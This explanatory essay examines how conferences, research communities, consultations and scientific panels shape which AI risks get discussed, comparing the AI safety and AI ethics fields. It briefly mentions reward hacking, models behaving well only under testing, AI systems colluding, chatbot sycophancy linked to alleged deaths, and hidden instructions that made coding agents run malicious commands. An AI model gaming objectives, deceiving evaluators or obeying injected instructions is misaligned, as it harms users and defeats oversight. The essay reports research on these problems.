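# Is AI Dangerous? How Universities, Research Networks and Public Consultations Decide Which AI Risks Get Discussed

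## What is being asked, and who does the asking

Researchers, companies, governments and ordinary residents argue over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, often in forums. A forum is any organised setting in which people discuss AI risk and somebody summarises the discussion, such as a conference, scientific panel, open letter, staged debate, citizens' assembly or government consultation. The body that sets up a forum is its convener. A minister with no time to read the technical research may know the subject mainly through these summaries, so it matters how conveners produce them.

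### Several questions in one

Nobody can answer "Is AI dangerous?" without knowing which systems the question is about. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) points out that on social media alone, "AI" can mean the algorithm that picks what a user sees or a fake account that posts as if it were a person. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit to survey the evidence. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier AI. Someone worried about a biased hiring tool and someone worried about a frontier model can both say "AI is dangerous" and mean different things.

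Anyone asking whether AI is dangerous also needs to specify the harm and who suffers it. A lost job, a stolen pension and a mass poisoning call for different evidence and remedies. The answer also depends on how likely the harm is and whether the comparison is with a world that lacks the system, a human doing the same work, or a rival country building it first. Policymakers also weigh the risk of acting too early and entrenching measures that do not work against the risk of leaving people exposed while waiting for firm evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

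Hazard, harm and risk mean different things, though speakers often use them interchangeably. A hazard is a possible source of damage, such as a chatbot's ability to give accurate laboratory instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The harm is the illness and death that follow if somebody uses the instructions successfully. The risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers had seen signs of a hazard, but nobody could put a firm figure on the risk because it remained hard to tell how far material obstacles would still stop novices.

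The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. In an invented example, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 10 million people gives 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same score as a fault certain to kill 1,000 people every year. A panel that ranks hazards by documented damage will put the fault far above the catastrophe, and one that ranks them by worst case will reverse the order, even if both have the same facts. One remedy is to keep the components separate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on a database of AI incidents and hazards kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has separate entries for the evidence behind each risk and for its severity.

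### The main classes of AI risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes:

- Malicious use covers people who turn AI to fraud, blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks or the making of biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions run from fabricated information and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
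- Systemic risks come from wide use across society, even where each system works as intended, and include lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

The 2025 edition of the same report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The better-known division, between present harms and catastrophic or existential risk, cuts across these classes, since fraud and an engineered pandemic both fall under malicious use. Scams using AI-generated content are well documented, whereas the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The same label can also mean different things in different forums. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models,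 but Bengio and colleagues use the term differently.

### Framing, agenda-setting and non-decisions

A convener can affect what people conclude about AI without arguing for any conclusion. Long before the current debate about AI, political scientists and communication scholars described three ways this happens.

The best-known of these is framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Its main example is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, but when it was worded as "400 people will die", 22 percent did. Entman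 adds that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes.

One AI example is "If we slow down, China wins", which Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call the main argument that American AI companies and officials use against binding regulation. In this argument, the problem is losing the lead, the cause is American restraint, the judgement is that a Chinese lead would be worse than moving too fast, and the remedy is to keep going. Landemore, a political scientist, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, instead describe the race as a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating and players break away only because they fear others will. In their description, the problem is a lack of trust, and the remedy is a way for rivals to check on one another. Either description could be accurate, but they point towards different policies.

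Anthis and colleagues looked for frames of this kind in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and in 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They found three recurring disputes: whether AI is designed by engineers from the top down or emerges from scale, whether an AI system is a tool or a kind of mind, and whether to slow down or speed up development.

Audiences can resist framing, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anybody. But he also raises a problem for anyone who claims to report what the public wants. If three framings of an issue draw 40, 50 and 60 percent approval, people would have to agree on which framing was fair before they could say which figure is the public's real opinion, and the fairness of the framing is usually part of the dispute.

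Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people pay attention to, rather than over their opinions on those issues. In the classic test, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. The voters had not yet firmly decided how to vote, and were asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw then measured how much coverage each issue got in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied most of the town's political news. The correlation between the voters' ranking of the issues and the ranking by coverage was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole more closely than the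 news about their own side.

Those numbers are startling but need some caution. The article's tables list only five main issues, and a correlation over so few points can easily be high. Editors and voters may also have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw said their correlations were consistent with the effect but did not prove it. Later work extended the idea from which issues are prominent to which features of an issue are prominent. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observed that this change brought the idea closer to framing.

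The scope of the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues shows how the idea applies to AI. The report recommends no particular policy, but it covers eight risks in a section each, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and has no section on copyright. An official who reads only this report is free to reach any conclusion about cyberattacks but has no particular reason to think about copyright.

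Bengio and colleagues announced that omission and gave reasons for it. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes a less visible kind, "nondecision-making", which is the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Their earlier paper, *Two Faces of Power* (1962), applies the idea to a study of New Haven, Connecticut, by the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl noted that a citizens' commission had never vetoed the mayor's proposals and took this as evidence that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose, which would have left the same record of decisions.

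Colombia's science ministry held a public consultation on a roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. The title treats adoption as settled, so a resident who wanted some kinds of AI kept out altogether would have been answering a question the ministry had not asked. Officials may have intended this, or the alternative may never have occurred to them. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz's term "nondecision" fails to separate covert control from a general bias in how a society does things. Showing control would require more, such as evidence that somebody proposed the missing option and the convener turned it down.

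### Four choices that every convener makes

Forums on AI take many forms. Researchers hold conferences for one another. Scientific panels, such as the one the United Nations has set up, review evidence for governments. Signatories of an open letter endorse a finished text. In a staged debate, such as the 2023 Munk Debate on AI, speakers argue for and against a motion. Organisers of a citizens' assembly use a weighted lottery to pick residents, who hear evidence and make recommendations. In a written consultation, a government invites comments from anyone, and AI companies have run their own consultations. Whatever the form, the convener has to settle four things.

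Which AI risks get discussed depends partly on the question people are asked. They can only sign an open letter or decline, and can only vote for or against a debate motion. People consulted on how to adopt AI well are not being asked whether to adopt it.

Another is the list of hazards, which may be explicit, as in a panel's table of contents, or contained in the background papers that participants receive.

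The convener also decides who speaks, whether by invitation, by lottery, or by admitting anyone who wants to take part. Open participation does not guarantee a cross-section of the public. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that 42 of the 73 responses to the Colombian consultation came from academia.

Finally, each format has its own way of summing up views. The organisers of an open letter can count signatures, but the count does not cover people who read the letter and declined to sign. Debate organisers can poll the audience before and after. Officials who receive several hundred comments have to summarise them and decide what counts as a theme. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text of the *International AI Safety Report*, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or supporting government.

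### How much say the public gets

The Spectrum of Public Participation is a standard way to describe how much influence participants have in forums that a decision-maker convenes. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) publishes the Spectrum, dates it to 1998 and credits it to Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michaelson and Doug Sarno. Each of its five levels pairs a goal with a promise to the public. IAP2 (2018) lists the levels as follows.

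| Level | What the convener sets out to do | What the convener promises |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced, objective information | To keep them informed |
| Consult | Obtain feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so as to understand and consider their concerns | To reflect those concerns directly in the options, and report how the input influenced the decision |
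| Collaborate | Act as partners at every stage, including the choice of a solution | To build in people's advice as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides |

IAP2 regards different levels of the Spectrum as legitimate for different goals, timetables and budgets, though people often read it as a ladder with "empower" as the rung to aim for. Its designers laid it out from left to right to avoid that impression, according to the facilitator Max Hardy, who is quoted in Social Pinpoint's *Reflecting on the IAP2 Public Participation Spectrum*. IAP2 stresses the promise attached to each level. A government that consults and then never explains what it did with the comments has broken that promise, however many people took part. Aaronson and Moreno used the Spectrum to judge AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United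 States, and concluded that officials in all three had failed to create such a feedback loop. A government that never adopted IAP2's standard might dispute that verdict.

IAP2 may soon stop counting "inform", the bottom level, as a level of participation, because one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. It surveyed practitioners on proposed changes until June (IAP2, 2026), and a working group submitted its recommendations, including this one, in late July. Susanne Bankhead, who took part in the discussions, describes the plan in JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026). IAP2 had not yet approved it when she wrote.

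The Spectrum measures how much influence participants are promised, but it does not test whether the question was fair or the list of hazards complete. It also does not fit an open letter or a staged debate very well, since there may be no decision-maker to promise anything.

### From Puerto Rico to September 2026

- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's future.
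- January 2017: the institute held a second conference at Asilomar, California.
- March 2023: it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- June 2023: the Munk Debate on AI took place in Toronto.
- November 2023: the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025) followed.
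- January 2025: the first *International AI Safety Report* came out.
- February 2026: the second edition appeared, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, Landemore and Tang report, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had urged Washington to back an international slowdown.

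## Research communities and the universities that house them

When the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico in 2015, few academics took alignment seriously. Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act according to human values. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to that of people being recruited to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic".

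AI's enormous improvement in those years is one explanation. Another is that people supplied the problems, jobs, training, money and publication venues that researchers need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave newcomers a common text. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year, divided the worry about AI into five technical problems (Roytburg and Miller, 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*). One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Venues took longer to develop, and according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), AI safety had regular workshops at the large AI conferences but still no conference of its own. Transformer reports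 that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

A serious risk that lacks all of this support will have few specialists, and an official who wants expert advice about it may not find anyone to ask.

### The AI safety community

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology at UCLA, and four colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share beliefs about a problem, standards of evidence and policy aims. They trace it to the study of existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Ahmed says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that philosophy graduate students at Oxford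 and Cambridge started the movement. Some members became longtermists, who give great moral weight to people living centuries from now. They therefore think preventing extinction matters even more than it would if only people alive today counted.

The notice for one of Ahmed's talks, the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), lists four sites at which the community sustains itself:

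- Online community-building covers career advice and web forums, where newcomers find both arguments and jobs.
- AI forecasting puts dates and probabilities on advanced AI, which makes a speculative event easier to plan for.
- Research papers turn the community's worries into technical work, and many appear on forums without peer review.
- Prize competitions pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions that the community considers important.

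Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this path with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, moves on to the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted by forum members. Real campus groups still recruit students, and 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania.

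The team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Ahmed told Overthink that the people they found came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy. They had often read the same books by Bostrom and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. She told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some grants had bought computer science professors out of a term's teaching, and that recipients could treat the money as just another grant without asking what project was behind it.

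This evidence shows how the network works but not how much of AI safety research it covers, because a search that starts with an effective altruist's grants will find many effective altruists. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so they had no comparison to show whether it is unusual for people in a young field to share books, friends and funders. By 2025 Ahmed was presenting early results from interviews with people who work on alignment, which could fill part of the gap.

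On one of the forums the paper describes, the replies were about its writing. A reader found the introduction hard to follow and could not find the main takeaway. Members have answered the wider criticism more fully, and some accept it. When a survey asked 17 prominent safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The commentator Anton Leicht defends a narrower approach. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

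### The AI ethics community

AI ethics grew out of harms that researchers could already document. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's methods to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They write that when a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose values the objective represents and what older inequities the system has absorbed.

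Two AI ethics conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), date from 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counts 1,770 papers from the two by July 2025 and identifies no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. AI ethics also has institutes outside university departments, including Data & Society and AI Now, which began at New York University. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, after a disputed exit from Google, with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors.

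Funding is a recurring complaint. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that work premised on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks, receives far more funding than work on everyday social harms, though she gives no totals. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism was driving the research agenda of AI as a whole. Some critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

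AI ethics researchers have also had trouble getting published. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that papers about power in the AI industry repeatedly failed to get published, even at interdisciplinary computing venues, partly because reviewers found them too negative about the community. They collected such papers for a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Ahmed's paper appeared in that issue. Critics also fault AI safety for peer review among like-minded people, and both fields turned to it because established venues seemed closed. It is hard to tell whether AI ethics is equally insular because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, it has received no scholarly analysis equivalent to the work on AI safety.

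### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between the two communities. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve AI conference venues, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 hand-sorted papers, the keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but also matched many papers that belonged to neither field. They therefore used a language model to check the 11,831 papers that matched, which left 6,442. In a sample of 120 decisions, the model's matched one human checker's 109 times and the other's 113 times.

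Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. They called a paper purely safety if it scored 1, purely ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored in between. Of the papers, 44.6 percent were purely safety, 45.9 percent purely ethics and 9.5 percent mixed. The researchers labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

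Their main measure is homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. If SS is the number of links between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors and SE the number between one of each, then:

homophily = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE)

Homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same group, was 83.1 percent overall. Safety authors had 73.5 percent of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 percent with other ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups counts in each group's figure but only once in the total. For every such link there were about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83 percent, were within a group. If the two groups were equal in size and people chose co-authors without regard to group, homophily would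 be about 50 percent.

Some of this gap comes from how authors are labelled. A joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors will tend to get the same label. Taken literally, the definitions rule out a link between a purely safety author and a purely ethics author, since their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. The links across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned those authors to a side. They checked their result against networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling cannot correct for the problem because it also separates the labels from the papers that produced them.

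Mixed authors are common in the study, partly because of how it filters the data. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection because the network was too sparse to analyse with them included. This cut the network from 20,690 authors to 4,564 and raised the share of mixed authors from 18.3 to 51.0 percent. The rise is partly mechanical, because a second paper gives an author another chance to match a word from the other list, and the safety list includes ordinary research terms such as "testing" and "validation". Still, about half of the people who publish repeatedly in this area have used the vocabulary of both sides. The filter also removes newcomers, whose habits may differ.

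Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics authors to find out how few people connect the two communities. They repeated this with the safety and ethics labels shuffled, and again with the co-author links rewired at random, keeping each author's number of links the same.

| Share of safety–ethics chains passing through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
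|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The best-connected 5%, after removing 200 top authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few go-betweens. Their results for randomised networks suggest that prolific authors would dominate the chains linking the fields anyway. The real network also held up better than the rewired one when the top authors were removed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is unusually fragile.

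The figures for reachability are also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if labels were random. But only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs could, against 23.6 percent of safety–safety pairs. Overall, the evidence supports a separation between the communities, but a weaker one than the headline figure suggests. It is also limited as evidence about effective altruism, because "safety" here includes any work on making models robust or harder to misuse.

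The gap matters to policymakers if, as Roytburg and Miller believe, each community gives them only its own list of risks. Roytburg and Miller complain that international safety reports have largely neglected bias. This criticism fits the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* better than the 2025 edition they cite, which still covered bias.

### Bridging people or bridging problems

Roytburg and Miller want to bring researchers from the two fields together. They suggest joint conference tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and benchmarks that test both a model's resistance to misuse and its fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would start with the problems the two fields share.

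They describe four ways of handling the tension. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to engage with it, or share a conference while talking past each other, which they call "compartmentalized coexistence". They prefer the fourth, "critical bridging", which means setting out the disagreements openly while looking for work to do together. Bridging could connect communities, worldviews or problems, and they chose problems.

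The study compared 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, which came from an earlier review and from safety labs and individual researchers. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Seven kinds of risk stood out in both fields, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The algorithmic management of workers and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, while AI systems that improve themselves or collude appeared almost entirely in safety papers.

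Ethics and safety researchers can work on the same problem with different aims. Both want explanations of a model's behaviour, but ethics researchers want them so that people can hold somebody accountable when the model fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. The two fields' abstracts have grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent convergence by making everyone's prose sound the same.

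Researchers who disagree about how likely extinction is can still work together on specific problems, such as repairing a misleading benchmark. But Roytburg and Miller think the barriers to collaboration are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, a list of common problems will not be enough to start many collaborations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not examine communities and worldviews because that would take sociological and anthropological research. They also accept that some disagreements cannot be bridged, and that confrontation may be more useful than compromise where compromise would weaken regulation.

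### Should "AI safety" mean preventing any harm?

A wider definition of AI safety would remove the boundary, at least on paper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest such definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. An audit of a biased hiring tool would then be safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that many people in the field use the term differently, often for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, but they argue for the wide definition anyway. They think efforts to prevent harm should compete on their merits, whichever tradition they come from.

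Leicht's worry about a popular movement applies here too. If AI safety takes in every concern, existential risk may drop out of the resulting legislation. There is also a methodological objection. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment needs unusual standards of evidence. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and can report its average score, whereas alignment researchers have to show that a catastrophic failure will not happen, even under attack or if the model behaves well only during tests. Navaie's terminology suggests an answer, however, because it keeps "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent harm and "alignment" for the narrower technical problem.

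The vagueness of "AI safety" has political uses. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls it a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can work on together without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety matter, while California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and severe financial damage. A model could have satisfied one and failed the other. A convener who invites "AI safety experts" has therefore not settled which risks they will discuss.

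### Insularity and the case for working outside universities

Much of AI safety research now happens in companies and nonprofits. An article in Transformer describes a small community of friends, colleagues and partners in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, many of whom depend on the same donors. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close ties to effective altruism. It has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Even researchers with jobs in alignment must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a selective discussion site.

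One argument for this arrangement is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Academics also lack computing power. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Peer review in computer science is working poorly, and some overworked reviewers leave it to ChatGPT. Nonprofits can also escape commercial pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications. When most academics considered alignment fringe, its researchers had little choice but to build the field outside academia.

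Close ties may still be lowering the quality of the research. Transformer reports complaints from academics that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream venues. Navaie looked for outside checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. However, only one person coded the papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and the pilot had no comparison group from AI ethics or the rest of machine learning.

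Researchers who want to move quickly have good reason to avoid slow journals, but less reason to avoid outside critics, who can read a paper online within days. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in traditional venues, some said they were too busy, but others did not know how to write such papers or were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who avoid traditional venues also give up some of the public trust that universities enjoy.

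### University money and IASEAI

Moving the work into universities does not necessarily change who pays for it. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to help start Russell's centre at Berkeley, and some of Coefficient Giving's current grants go to universities. Ahmed told Overthink that the movement had also helped create a $20 million pool of grants at the US National Science Foundation. She would like more disclosure. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had found people on the community's forums advising one another to play down a project's links with effective altruism.

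Donors do not have complete control, though. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze fundraising and hiring at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, and the institute closed in 2024. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum author's analysis of the field's funding, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes and agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere entered the field. This makes researchers less dependent on one donor, but gives governments more influence over which risks researchers study.

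The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most direct attempt at common ground between AI safety and AI ethics. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, and Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second, in 2026. They praise it for bringing the fields together but note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in different tracks, which could easily become the compartmentalised coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe. They suggest that some tracks require technical and social scientists to write papers together. IASEAI was not among the twelve venues they studied, so their data cannot show whether people who meet there go on to collaborate.

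## Scientific panels and lists of risks

Researchers publish more about AI risk than any ministry could read, so governments ask groups of experts to review the research and write an assessment of what it supports. These assessments are close to official lists of risks.

Governments first set a mandate, stating what the experts should assess and sometimes what they must leave out. Somebody then chooses the authors, who work out the scope in detail, decide what kinds of evidence to accept and write a draft. Reviewers comment, and the authors decide which comments to act on. Disagreements usually remain, and the authors can print a minority view, describe the dispute without naming anyone, or word a sentence loosely enough for everybody to accept. A risk can gain or lose a chapter at any of these stages, and an official who sees only the finished text may not be able to tell at which stage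 that happened.

### The *International AI Safety Report*

The countries that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one expert to advise on the 2026 edition. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, even though American companies develop many of the leading models.

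The nominees gave technical feedback and had no veto. Bengio and more than 30 writers had full discretion over the text. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, ran the secretariat.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. Senior advisers, the nominees, civil society organisations and 18 industry organisations then read a consolidated draft. The industry organisations included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some reviewers worked for companies whose models the report assesses. These reviewers also know things about the models that outsiders do not, which is a good reason to consult them. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate".

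Several members of the AI safety community contributed. Stuart Russell was a senior adviser, Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research was one of the writers, and Marius Hobbhahn and Anton Leicht commented informally. But the contributors also included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of "critical bridging", and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for doubting dramatic predictions about AI.

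Two decisions about scope did most to shape the list of risks. One was to cover only general-purpose AI. This excludes tools that do a single job, such as a hiring tool or the kind of face classifier that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. It includes some specialised biology models, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. Bengio and colleagues count such models as general-purpose if people can adapt them to a variety of tasks.

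The other decision was to concentrate on "emerging risks". Bengio and colleagues reason that policymakers need most help where scientific understanding is weakest. This rule can exclude a harm that researchers already understand well, however much damage it does. Bengio and colleagues do not apply it strictly, since they keep a section on AI-generated scams, which are well documented.

### Children as a test of the list

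The report groups risks into three classes (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) according to how the harm comes about rather than who suffers it. None of the classes is specific to children, so a section discusses children only if its writer thinks to include them.

Oxford CCAI's *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children*, a post by a University of Oxford group that works on child-centred AI, argues that this left significant gaps in the report's evidence on how AI affects the autonomy of children, who are still developing. The report treats human autonomy as a central concern, but its executive summary supports this criticism. The summary's paragraph on autonomy covers weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in AI outputs and companion apps with tens of millions of users, but doesn't distinguish children's use from adults'.

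The Oxford group was promoting its own white paper on children, so it had an interest in finding the gap. But its complaint is hard to dismiss if the report aims to examine what is least understood, because the effect of AI companions on children is an obvious candidate.

### The UN panel

The UN has set up a standing body with a wider brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the panel's preliminary report (2026), the General Assembly created it in 2025 and in February 2026 appointed its 40 members for three-year terms, from more than 2,600 candidates. The membership is balanced by sex and includes people from all five of the UN's regional groups. Members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, gave money or other support.

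The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). It sorts its findings into seven domains, which cover benefits as well as risks:

- AI science, advances and trajectories: capabilities are growing faster than researchers' ability to measure them.
- Societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture: in a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary students, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice but underperformed in a later test.
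- Economic implications: forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent in ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply lower wages.
- Security, systems and the environment: attackers who hid instructions in documents and code tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.
- Human rights, information and democracy: false claims from models tuned for persuasion were as convincing as true ones.
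- Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety: the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025.
- Management, governance and reliability: more than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work.

The members had about three months and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 shorter meetings online. Wider consultation with outside experts is still to come. The speed shows in inconsistencies between sections. The executive summary states that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives a figure of roughly 60 percent, compared with 1940, and only for the United States.

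A more serious slip concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. In the summary, the panel links sycophancy to "documented deaths". In the fuller account, it writes that court cases *allege* that chatbots' failures led to deaths. Nobody disputes that people died, but the courts still have to decide what part the chatbots played. An official who reads only the summary will take the link as established.

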